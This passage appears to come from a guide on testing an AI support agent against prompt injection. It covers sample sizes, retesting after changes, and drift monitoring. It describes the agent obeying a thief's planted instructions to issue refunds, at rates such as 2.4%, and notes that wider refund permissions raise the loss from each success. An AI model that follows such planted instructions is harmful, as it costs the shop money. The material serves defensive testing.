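The shop can save work by measuring only the link that has changed. If a new prompt halves the model's obedience rate from 8% to 4%, the rate for the whole chain also halves, from 2.4% to 1.2%. Showing this takes about 1,930 full runs per version on the whole chain, but only about 555 single-call replays on the saved contexts of tickets that passed the guardrail. A small joint test can then confirm that nothing else has changed.

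All these figures assume independent tries. If the tester repeats each text five times and the repeats have a correlation of 0.5, he needs three times as many tries, so 435 becomes 1,305. Running the same texts on both versions and comparing the results text by text usually reduces the number, because some texts are stronger than others.

At a 5% significance level, a team that tests 20 releases with no real change should also expect about one false alarm. When a routine comparison shows a difference, it is sensible to repeat the comparison with new texts before rolling back a release.

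### Which changes reopen which tests

OWASP recommends running attack tests regularly, and at least before each deployment. Repeating the full 20-day assessment for every release would be wasteful because most changes leave some earlier results valid.

| Change | Repeat | Usually still valid |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Replays of saved contexts; whole-agent runs on every input | Direct calls to tools; stub tests |
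| New system prompt | The same, with newly saved contexts | Direct calls; stub tests |
| New tool | Direct calls to it; stub sequences that combine it with the old tools; replays and agent runs, since its description enters the context | Direct calls to the old tools |
| Wider permission for an existing tool | Direct calls from two accounts; stub tests; joint tests of any harm that is now possible | Replays, if the tool's description is the same |
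| New guardrail or setting | Attack texts and honest tickets through the whole loop; the model's rate on whatever now passes | Direct calls to tools |
| New code in the refund service | Direct calls; stub tests | Replays |
| New source for the search index | Searches with different users' credentials; planted documents | Tests of unrelated tools |

A permission change is easy to underestimate. If the shop raises the limit for automatic refunds from $50 to $200, the model receives the same tickets and may follow the thief's instructions just as often. The success rate would then stay at 2.4%, but the possible loss from each success would be four times as large. A dashboard that tracks only attack success rates would not show that increase.

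Some changes happen without a release. A provider may update a hosted model, a supplier may edit a tool's description, and a customer may post a new answer in the knowledge base. To catch these, the shop can replay a small fixed set of contexts every night and compare tool definitions with a saved copy. With 50 replays a night, it would notice a jump from 3% to 30% almost immediately but would need weeks of results to notice a rise from 3% to 4%.

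If the shop accepts the risk from a finding instead of fixing it, it should record who accepted the risk, what figures they relied on, and which changes would reopen the decision. Accepting a 2.4% chance of losing $50 does not mean accepting a 2.4% chance of losing $200, or the risks of giving the assistant access to customers' addresses.
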